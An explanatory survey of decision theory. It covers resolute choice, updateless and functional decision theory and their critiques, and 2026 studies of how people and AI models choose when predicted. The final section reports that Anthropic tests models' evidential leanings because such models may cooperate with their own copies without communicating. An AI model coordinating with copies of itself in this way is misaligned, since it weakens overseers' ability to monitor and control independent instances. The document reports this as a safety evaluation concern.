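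Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones depends on how accurately they recognise other players' dispositions. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player it exploits gets 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability 0.8, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it is fooled into cooperating with probability 0.2, and otherwise both defect. Constrained maximisers then average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the averages are 1.1 and 1.4, so constrained maximisers do worse.

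Gauthier then argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers reject this step. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010) objects that other people can reward an irrational disposition without making the resulting act any more reasonable. A person surrounded by extortionists may benefit from being disposed to ignore all threats, but that doesn't make it sensible to ignore a threat to destroy the world. Gauthier later restricted his view to plans that, when carried out, leave the agent better off than if they had never had the plan. On that view, the traveller should still pay the driver, but someone who has just lost Omega's coin toss has no such reason to pay.

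In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of *resolute choice*, an agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if breaking it looks better when the time comes to act. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it will abandon the plan and makes its earlier choices with that in mind. The CDT buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer is a sophisticated agent.

Resoluteness can help even without a predictor. In a puzzle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the others, accepting one more piece makes her better off. A CDT or EDT agent that treats the choices as independent therefore accepts every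 piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A resolute Eve plans to stop after a hundred pieces and follows the plan, so she gets nearly the whole apple and stays in Eden.

Resolute choice doesn't help someone whom Omega takes by surprise, because that person has no plan to carry out. It also doesn't specify how to rank the possible plans. It requires only that the agent choose a plan as it would if it could settle everything at the start, and then carry it out.

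Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair Gauthier's disposition-based theory. It assesses dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the agent visits the predictor. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. Critics on LessWrong objected that the critical point may come too late if the predictor relied on facts from before the agent was born.

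### Cohesive and updateless decision theory

Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. It doesn't require them to have made a plan. Let P₀ and u₀ be the agent's *initial* probabilities and utilities, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the ways the world might turn out. Then

value of a policy = P₀(*w*₁ : policy) × u₀(*w*₁) + P₀(*w*₂ : policy) × u₀(*w*₂) + …

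The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does what that policy prescribes for the present situation. The value can be calculated with either evidential or causal probabilities, so the theory has two versions. Meacham considers several readings of "initial" probabilities and finds it more attractive to use those an agent ought to have with no evidence than those it actually started life with.

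A natural objection is that the agent ignores what it has learned. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives an example in which you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tried both and prefer hummus. It argues that your old beliefs are no reason to choose avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless choice, replies in the comments that the best policy by your old beliefs was to choose whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer, so you would choose hummus. Following the best policy gives the same result as updating on the evidence unless what you would do in one situation affects what happens in another, as it does when someone predicts you.

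Cohesive decision theory gives odd advice of its own. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar but will probably drink if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a similar idea, starting from computer science, which others later named *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Dai imagines an AI that knows its own program and receives an input containing all its memories and observations. For each possible output, the AI considers what would follow if its program returned that output on that input. The consequences include the behaviour of every other program that runs the AI's program as a part, or whose output must logically match the AI's. The AI never explicitly updates its probabilities, but it can still learn from experience.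 Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. An AI that wants its forecasts to score well over all possible orders of drawing will give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second.

Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, which causes trouble when copies need to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, win $10 each if they choose different letters. Neither can work out its own best letter without knowing the other's. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the revised version, which chooses a complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

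EU(*f*) = M(*f*, E₁) × U(E₁) + M(*f*, E₂) × U(E₂) + …

Each E is a possible history, U(E) is its utility, and M(*f*, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*. Both copies can now select the mapping "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B".

Meacham's and Dai's theories both rank policies by how good they looked before the agent saw any evidence, then apply the best one to whatever the agent has observed. They differ mainly in how they connect a policy to the rest of the world. Meacham uses the ordinary causal or evidential connections, so his two versions are in effect an updateless CDT and an updateless EDT. Dai adds logical connections between programs, as FDT does.

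| | Counterfactual mugging, without warning | Newcomb's problem, with a forecast from before the agent's birth | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | Takes both | Defects |
| EDT | Refuses | Takes one | Cooperates |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | Pays | Takes both | Defects |
| Cohesive theory, evidential version | Pays | Takes one | Cooperates |
| Updateless theory | Pays | Takes one | Cooperates |

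The theories in the last two rows give the same recommendations in these cases, and both also recommend refusing to pay in XOR blackmail, but they can disagree about the smoking lesion. An agent that chooses policies on evidential grounds may abstain, because a policy of abstaining is evidence that it doesn't have the lesion. An agent that considers only logical consequences would smoke, because the presence of the lesion presumably doesn't follow logically from the output of anyone's program.

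In a footnote, Meacham also sketches a "global" theory that assigns a policy to every possible agent at once. This would let separate agents coordinate, as Dai's theory does, but it assumes a single correct set of starting probabilities.

### Blackmail by a predictor

These theories are attractive partly because they resist extortion. In XOR blackmail the letter-writer doesn't cause the termites, but an ordinary blackmailer can carry out his threat. If he threatens only people he expects to pay, someone who would refuse rarely receives a threat.

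In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks this gives the wrong answer once the threat has arrived. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and you are certain never to be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you would be "insane" not to pay, because although not being blackmailed would be better, that is no longer one of your options.

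Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million. If he misjudges 1% of people, someone who would refuse loses $10,000 on average, and someone who would pay the $1 he demands loses 99 cents. Paying is then the better policy, so an updateless agent would pay too. Refusing is better only if his error rate is below about one in a million. For a demand of $1,000, the threshold is about one in a thousand.

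Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He adds that we can also get agents who resist blackmail by giving them different desires. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit can refuse while following CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave that person alone. Different desires also help in a prisoner's dilemma between people who care about each other, but Schwarz accepts that his CDT agent would still take both transparent boxes.

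### The Bomb case

MacAskill designed a case in which following the best policy is fatal. There are two open boxes, Left and Right, and you must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you. She would put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note explaining that she did predict this. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and no one will ever predict you again.

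CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, and the calculation for an updateless agent is similar. If you would take Left even on seeing a bomb, there is almost certainly no bomb and you save $100. The chance of dying is 10⁻²⁴, so Left is the better policy unless staying alive is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. People accept much larger risks to save $100, such as driving across town for a discount.

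But you can see the bomb, so you know exactly what each option will bring. MacAskill argues that in such cases you should choose the option that brings you most, a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Applying it requires no theory of probability. You also lack the usual reasons for keeping to a policy that harms you, since there is nobody left to deter or impress and no later game in which a reputation could help you. The people who save $100 in the calculation are merely possible versions of you, and you would be dying in agony for their benefit. MacAskill considers this worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

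Dai points out that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb. If it didn't, your response to seeing one had no effect on the prediction, and UDT recommends Right. The objection works only if the simulation also saw a bomb. You then can't tell whether you are the simulation, and a person who cares only about their current self would take Right, for the same reason that a selfish CDT agent in that position takes both of Newcomb's boxes. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any individual in them as "me". Dai concludes that a version of MacAskill's argument succeeds for humans, who plausibly have such values. He doesn't think it matters much for AI, since it doesn't seem sensible to build an AI with those values.

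Demski defends the recommendation itself. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, so that we can assess a policy over everything that might have happened. Left does extremely well by that standard. His proposal makes the comparison precise, but it depends on the assumption that you should still give weight to outcomes you know didn't happen, which MacAskill disputes.

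Guaranteed Payoffs has a drawback too. The traveller who reaches town also knows exactly what paying and refusing will bring, and the principle requires him to refuse. If the driver were infallible, nobody who followed the principle would leave the desert. MacAskill can reply that it is good to be the sort of person who pays, although the act of paying is irrational. His preferred view, "global" CDT, evaluates dispositions and acts each by their own consequences.

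Another defence of taking Left compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he first predicts whether it will pay. A company that would refuse is almost never attacked. If he mispredicts and attacks it anyway, it loses its data, but refusing is still a good policy because it normally prevents attacks. The only change from Bomb is that the predictor has a motive. On this view, Bomb is a game between two players, and a good strategy for a game often loses in some situations.

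The comparison explains why someone would want the policy, but not whether they should carry it out. Game theorists commonly ask whether a threatened response is *credible*, meaning the player would still choose it when the time came. By that test, a company that cares only about this one attack should pay after the criminal has encrypted its data. Real companies often have another reason to refuse, because other criminals are watching, but MacAskill deliberately removed that reason from Bomb.

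### Commitment instead of rational choice

Some defenders of updateless choice suggest that much of the dispute comes from calling these rules theories of *rational choice*. The rules could instead form a theory of commitment, meaning a theory of what an agent should commit its future self to doing. Almost everyone agrees that, before the desert trip, it is good to be committed to paying the driver, so an agent could make one general commitment now to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. If it later faced the bomb, it would take Left because of that commitment, without claiming that burning to death was its best option.

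A two-boxer can accept most of this. Schwarz similarly distinguishes binding oneself to an act from deciding to do it. On his view, people who have truly bound themselves to one-boxing don't decide anything when they reach the boxes, because they are only carrying out the plan. A rational agent might therefore take one box, although it couldn't rationally *decide* to.

The two theories still differ under the new label. A CDT agent that makes the general commitment today has no reason to cover predictions made yesterday, whereas UDT recommends one-boxing for those predictions as well. The CDT agent also has to decide which predictors it is likely to meet, since a commitment that makes money with Omega loses money with No-mega.

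People also probably cannot bind themselves so firmly. Someone may sincerely resolve to take Left and still find, on seeing the bomb, that they can reach for the other box. They then have a decision to make, and they need a theory of rational choice to make it. A programmer can bind software more literally, by writing the policy into its code.

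## Functional decision theory and the question of when two algorithms are the same

Every copy of a program follows the policy written into it, including any copy that a predictor runs. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) therefore chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT as a single rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could manage. Most objections concern which other systems count as running the agent's algorithm. We need to know this to apply FDT, and critics doubt that there is always an answer.

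### How the theory works

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. This doesn't require a causal link, since humans and aliens who had never met could both build calculators that add correctly. Ordinary causation can also create subjunctive dependence, as when a clerk copies down what a calculator shows and would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidence does not create it. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, swapping the Paris one for a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink.

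An agent's way of making decisions is also a function, which turns beliefs, desires and observations into an act. An agent that follows FDT goes through these steps:

1. It draws a graph of what depends on what. The graph has one node for the agent's physical act and another, F, for the output of its decision function on its present inputs. Arrows run from F to the act and to anything else that computes the function or accurately models it.
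2. It sets F to one of the possible outputs, such as "take one box".
3. It recalculates everything downstream of F and leaves the rest of the graph alone.
4. It works out the expected utility of the result, does the same for every other possible output, and acts on the best one.

As a formula, with "do" marking a value that the agent sets instead of observing:

**FDT:** value of A = P(S₁ | do(F = A)) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | do(F = A)) × u(A, S₂) + …

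A CDT agent does the same calculation but sets the node for its act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

| | What changes with F | Value of each output |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The act and the prediction | One box $990,000, both boxes $11,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Both twins' acts | Cooperate $1,000,000, defect $1,000 |
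| Smoking lesion | The act only | Smoking is better by $1,000 × the chance of having the lesion |

FDT gives the same values as EDT for the first two problems, but it derives them from the arrows in the graph, not from the correlation alone. In the smoking problem, no arrow runs from F to the lesion, so the chance of cancer is the same whatever the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the lesion makes people like smoking and that the agent can't tell whether it likes smoking. The decision function of someone who likes smoking controls the agent's act only if the agent has the lesion, so the agent multiplies the $1,000 by the chance of having the lesion.

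An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that it will take one box, so it is also nearly certain that the box is full. It still does not take both, because when it considers doing so, it imagines its function giving a different output, in which case the predictor would have left the box empty.

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when the agent can see the result of the prediction. On seeing a million dollars in a transparent box, a CDT or EDT agent updates its beliefs and takes both boxes. An FDT agent instead uses what it sees to determine which node to set, in this case the output of its decision function *on seeing a full box*. If that output were "take both", the predictor would probably have left the box empty. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 in the other box, and it recommends paying the driver who rescued you from the desert for the same reason.

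Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the agent here, oddly, judges an act largely by imagining situations in which it never performs that act, because it would never have seen the full box. FDT therefore can't simply be CDT with a different reading of "if I were to take both boxes".

### The claim to beat both standard theories

Levinstein and Soares add a case in which CDT can never recommend the option with the best result. The man who has an appointment with Death can now climb Mount Olympus instead of going to Aleppo or Damascus. Either city is worth 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if he isn't. Climbing is worth 500 if Death is waiting on the mountain, because the man then gets to talk to the gods, and −1 otherwise. Wherever Death is, each city is worth more than the mountain, so climbing is a dominated option. But Death predicts perfectly, so people who climb get 500 and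 people who go to either city get 0. EDT and FDT both recommend climbing. They disagree about XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays and an FDT agent refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This claim depends heavily on what counts as fair, as one of their footnotes shows. In its example, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, and agents with other theories may not, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to FDT, but admit that they have no general way to convert such a problem into one that is equally unfair to another theory.

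Schwarz offers another case in which FDT seems to do worse than CDT. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. A defender could reply that, in a fair comparison, the CDT agent's father would also follow CDT and so would have remained childless. FDT then does better if we count people who never exist but worse if we compare only the living, and neither way of counting seems neutral between the theories.

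### Supposing that a function had a different output

A function's output on a given input is a matter of logic. If an agent's function returns "one box", the agent can evaluate two-boxing only by supposing something mathematically false, much like supposing that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Philosophers call this reasoning *counterpossible*. FDT needs a graph that shows what else would change under such a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for drawing one, which they call "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

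FDT has a serious problem because it requires agents to reason about what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it mathematically cannot give. Schwarz points out that mathematicians often suppose false things, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which a sum has a different result. The laws of physics rely on arithmetic, so that world may not contain atoms, or boxes of money.

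In October 2026, jessicata restated the difficulty for computer programs in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. Standard arithmetic can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, stops and returns this output". Because a program that stops has only one output, arithmetic can also disprove any claim that it returned something else, so adding such a claim to arithmetic produces a contradiction. jessicata concludes that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist and that nobody will be able to formalise FDT adequately.

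Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. This helps a little, but the mathematician doesn't know which supposition is impossible, whereas an agent that is nearly certain it will take one box still has to suppose that it takes both.

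Their other reply is that CDT has the same problem. They say a CDT agent imagines its body taking one box while its decision function still returns "both", which is like imagining a working calculator that shows the wrong sum. Schwarz denies this. When a causalist imagines you taking one box, he says, your decision function also returns "one box" in the imagined scenario, which is possible. He also wonders why an FDT agent can't similarly suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This could be true, so supposing it doesn't involve impossible mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they chose the harder supposition.

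### Whether there is a fact about which algorithm a system runs

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent would need to know which systems compute its function. MacAskill argues that often there is no fact of the matter. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. The circuits are the same in both cases, so whether a predictor runs your algorithm seems to depend on how someone chooses to interpret its outputs.

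If we count any system that matches under some interpretation, we get far too many matches. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to have the same structure as your decision procedure. You would then have to consider how your choice of boxes affects the economy.

One reader of the blog Bentham's Bulldog suggested using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. On that account, a physical system runs an algorithm only if its parts are organised so that they would also go through the right steps on other inputs. The two calculators would then be running the same algorithm with different labels. This seems a reasonable answer for exact copies, especially of software, since engineers routinely establish that two machines are running the same code.

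FDT is harder to apply to near-copies than to exact copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each get $1 million if all ten do. Ten CDT agents who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too. Ten FDT agents will vote, because each treats the others' decisions as depending on the same function. But ten real people would reason in slightly different ways, and Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has supplied. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) illustrates the problem with two successive AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It is hard to see what could settle whether the newer model's output would also be different if the older model's function had a different output.

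The same program can also receive different inputs. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who each know their own serial number. If at least one agent pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million. An agent that chooses its function's output only for its own serial number may treat the other 999 outputs as independent of that choice, and then nobody volunteers. An agent that chooses a complete policy covering every serial number, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, can choose one under which a single agent volunteers and the rest collect, for an average of about $999,000. A thousand policies achieve this, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

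### Simulators and genes

In the gene version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box for people who lack a certain gene, without modelling anyone's reasoning. Suppose 99% of people with the gene take both boxes and 99% of people without it take one. The gene still doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares also accept taking both boxes when the predictor goes by eye colour.

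FDT therefore agrees with CDT about any predictor that relies only on group statistics, such as the ones Neal thinks a rich experimenter could build today. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He argues that most ways of predicting people work like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. People who are inclined to one-box don't usually ask how the predictor works.

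A defender can accept this and say that one-boxing was never right when the prediction rests only on statistics. But if the predictor is 99% accurate for both choices, people who take one box in the gene version still average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. To explain why the agent should take both, the defender has to say that the one-boxers were lucky in their genes, which is the same appeal to luck that two-boxers have always made about everyone who wins the million.

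MacAskill also thinks the theory draws an arbitrary line. In the first of a series of cases, a gene causes money to appear in the box by some chemical route. In the second, a person looks at the gene and puts the money in. In each later case, the person understands a little more about how the gene affects people's choices, until in the last case they are running a full simulation. FDT recommends taking both boxes in the first case and one box in the last, so a tiny change somewhere in the series must reverse the recommendation.

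The jump seems less damaging than he suggests. If an agent assigns probability *d* to the prediction following its function, and otherwise treats the box as fixed, one-boxing is better once *d* passes 0.1%. The values of the two options change smoothly with *d*, and every theory that compares expected utilities has a point where the better option changes. But FDT doesn't yet specify what *d* is the probability of. Levinstein and Soares seem to give conflicting answers. They write that if Death predicts reliably, his decision depends on your algorithm whatever method he uses, but they deny any such dependence for an eye-colour predictor, which can also be reliable.

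A gene or lesion that influences how people reason is a further complication. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case of Joyce's in which you can shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot and certain to miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting +10, and not shooting 0. Since 80% of people with the lesion shoot and only 10% of the others do, two thirds of those who shoot have it, and EDT recommends not shooting. Levinstein and Soares reply that a lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, but can only make some people act without regard to what FDT recommends. In their model, an agent whose act FDT does control has the usual 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2 and FDT recommends it. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average.

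Levinstein and Soares treat Egan's psychopath button differently. They assume that being a psychopath partly consists in how your decision function responds to such choices, so they draw an arrow from F to psychopathy, and FDT recommends not pressing the button. If they had modelled psychopathy like the lesion, and 5% of people were psychopaths, pressing would have an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5, and FDT would recommend it. They mention that this other model is possible. FDT's advice in this case therefore depends mostly on how the modeller draws the graph.

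Neal proposes lining up cases between the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem and asking where a theory starts to disagree with CDT. In one of these cases, the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Neal thinks FDT should still recommend smoking, because the choices of other people with your decision function make no difference to you.

### Whether filling the gap turns FDT into EDT

An obvious way to avoid impossible suppositions is for the agent to imagine *learning*, before it has any other evidence, that its algorithm returns "one box", and ask how much money it would then expect. It would do the same for "both boxes" and choose the output with the higher expected payoff. This requires only ordinary conditional probabilities.

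Bentham's Bulldog objects that the result is updateless EDT, which applies EDT to policies from the standpoint of someone who hasn't yet seen the evidence. An agent following it would give the answers that FDT was supposed to avoid. It would one-box in the gene version, because learning that its algorithm returns "one box" would be good evidence that it lacks the gene. For the same reason, it would give up smoking if smoking were a sign of the lesion.

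A defender might then restrict the calculation to other algorithms, because a lesion isn't one. Bentham's Bulldog replies by imagining a program that checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your algorithm's output is evidence about what that program returned, so the restricted theory again recommends not smoking. The defender therefore needs a connection between algorithms other than identity or correlation, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that one exists.

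This is the strongest objection because it shows why the obvious repair fails, but it may overstate how bad updateless EDT would be. If the lesion works only by giving people a craving, then a policy of smoking when you have the craving is no evidence about whether you have the lesion, so an updateless evidentialist can adopt that policy and smoke. Updateless EDT and FDT differ when a gene or lesion influences the policy itself. Someone who cares mainly about twins, simulators and transparent boxes might lose little by accepting updateless EDT, though they would have to stop presenting FDT as an improvement on evidential reasoning.

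### A pragmatic version

Defenders can also give up trying to define sameness in general. A pragmatic version of FDT starts from CDT and departs from it only where the agent can find an equivalence, test it and use it. It has four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and how much that act is worth.
2. Look for processes in the world that are probably equivalent to the agent's own decision process. Two processes are equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives you the other.
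3. For each candidate, find the plan that does best if the other process follows along. Weight the result by the probability that the equivalence is real, and assume that the world otherwise behaves as CDT describes.
4. Adopt the best plan if it is worth more than CDT's act. If no plan is, do what CDT recommends.

The two calculators are equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign turns one into the other. The US economy doesn't count as equivalent because nobody has found a match that an agent could use. An engineer can test for equivalence by comparing code, trying many inputs to find one on which the two systems disagree, or running randomised trials to see whether a predictor follows people's decisions or only something correlated with them.

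Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and assigns probability *q* to the predictor having simulated it accurately. Taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, is worth $501,000. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $500,000, so the agent one-boxes if *q* is above 0.2%. In the gene version, the agent would need evidence that people's genes change with their decisions in order to one-box. There is no such evidence, so it takes both boxes.

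The first step can fail for an agent that trusts itself to one-box. Such an agent may be 99.95% sure that the box is full, which makes CDT's act worth $1,000,500. That is more than any plan could be worth, so the agent takes both boxes. To avoid this, it has to value CDT's act, like the plans, on the assumption that the simulation makes the same choice. But then the agent is making FDT's own comparison, weighted by the chance that the equivalence is real, and CDT no longer provides an independent baseline.

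This version gives a sensible account of when the verdict switches. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor relies on nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd person relying on gut feeling. It takes one box if the predictor simulates it. An agent clever enough to recognise when it is being simulated takes both boxes in reality again. The verdict can switch more than once as predictors and agents improve, because what the agent can exploit keeps changing.

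The pragmatic version keeps the idea that an agent should sometimes act on connections it doesn't cause, but drops the claim that there is one right answer for everyone in the same situation, since an agent that is better at finding equivalences may correctly choose differently. It also won't persuade two-boxers. A randomised trial can show that changing a program *before* the prediction changes the prediction, but they already accept that.

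### The theory's standing among philosophers

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended that they revise it heavily and resubmit. The editors rejected the paper, which had already gone through one round of revisions. Schwarz thought it made a significant point but was unclear, misdescribed the rival theories and overlooked similar proposals by Gauthier and Fisher. He says it wasn't rejected because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. The *Journal of Philosophy* did publish Levinstein and Soares's paper.

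FDT has gained few supporters since its publication, though the evidence on who accepts it comes from impressions rather than surveys. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that academic decision theorists didn't take FDT seriously, although many people in the rationalist community around the LessWrong forum did. Bentham's Bulldog first counted one academic supporter, Levinstein, then corrected the number to zero after learning that Levinstein doesn't accept the theory. At least one published decision theorist has since come forward as a supporter, and some defenders say that a good many philosophers at AI companies accept a version of FDT.

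The critics see some merit in the project. MacAskill thinks academic decision theorists focus on which acts are rational and say too little about what sort of agent to become, and he considers the rationalists' attention to that question distinctive and good.

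## What people and trained AI models choose when they are predicted

In 2026, researchers published a good deal of evidence about what people and AI models choose when they believe that something has predicted them. We can't infer this from arguments about which choice is rational. Some researchers asked for opinions about imagined cases, while others observed choices with money or points at stake, and the two methods don't always produce the same results.

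### People who believe an AI has predicted them

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes four online experiments with 1,305 people. Three of them used Newcomb's problem. A visible box always held $1, and a second box held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only the second box. Participants knew that they could no longer change the contents, but nobody told them how accurate the AI was. No AI actually predicted anything, so people who took only the second box gave up a dollar.

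| Experiment | Participants | Took one box after an AI prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One choice | 200 | 41% | 26% when a random wheel filled the box |
| 2. One choice, with or without a chat with the AI first | 601 | 42% with the chat, 45% without | 15.3% when a random process filled the box |
| 3. Imagined everyday cases | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction |
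| 4. Five rounds, with the AI always predicting two-boxing | 101 of 201 | 30.6% in the last round | 15.3%, from experiment 2 |

In the first two experiments combined, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39. About 43% of the people in the AI groups took one box, which lowered average earnings by 43 cents. This loss is 10.7% of the $4 that two-boxers would earn if the second box were always full, and 42.9% of the $1 they would earn if it were always empty.

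In the third experiment, participants only said what they would do in stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelancing platform. A human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so the effect isn't limited to AI predictions.

EDT doesn't explain these choices well. If the AI's accuracy is *p*, one box is worth $3 × *p* and both boxes are worth $1 + $3 × (1 − *p*), so an EDT agent takes one box only if *p* is above two thirds. In the second experiment, people who faced the AI put its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. One-boxers also didn't give significantly higher estimates than two-boxers.

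Naito and Shirado propose that people experience a prediction as something like an intention. People assume that the AI has foreseen what they will do, and then feel they should act consistently with the prediction. This is plausible, and a statistical model that includes both tendencies fits the choices best. But it can't account for the 15% to 26% of people who took one box when a random device had filled it, although CDT and EDT both recommend taking two in that case. Some of them may have misread the rules.

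The fourth experiment gave people feedback. When the AI predicted two-boxing every time, the share of one-boxers fell from just over half to 31%, so the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. Anyone who had worked out this pattern should have taken both boxes, since the second box was always empty. When the AI predicted one-boxing every time, the share of one-boxers hardly changed, even though people who took both boxes got $4 and saw that the AI's prediction was wrong.

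These results show that many people will give up a small sure gain when facing a predictor with no track record. We can't infer from them what people would do with a million dollars at stake and a predictor known to be right 99% of the time.

### A decision theory test for models

Hundreds of predictor problems are much easier to put to an AI model than to a person. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 537 multiple-choice questions about agents that interact with near-copies of themselves or face accurate predictions of their behaviour. Oesterheld, who also helped devise the offer that extracts money from CDT agents, wrote most of them.

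Of the questions, 407 ask about things with right answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a particular case. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether someone in Newcomb's problem *should* take one box. Researchers can score answers to the attitude questions for agreement with EDT or CDT, but not for correctness.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group of questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, as Epoch AI notes, and a perfect reasoner should get close to 100%. So leading models that favour one-boxing probably do so despite being able to follow the argument for two-boxing.

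### Ability and evidential answers

More capable models tend to choose EDT's answers to the attitude questions. Across all the models tested, the correlation between capability score and preference for EDT's answers is 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It is still 0.78 without Anthropic's models. The correlation is 0.97 among Claude models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

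Anthropic found this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7 and again in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It runs the test because models that lean towards EDT may cooperate with their own copies without communicating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds that both scores also rise when a model uses more computation on each answer. DTBench's developers made the same comparison for recent models but found the results too noisy to be very informative, because these models already score so highly.

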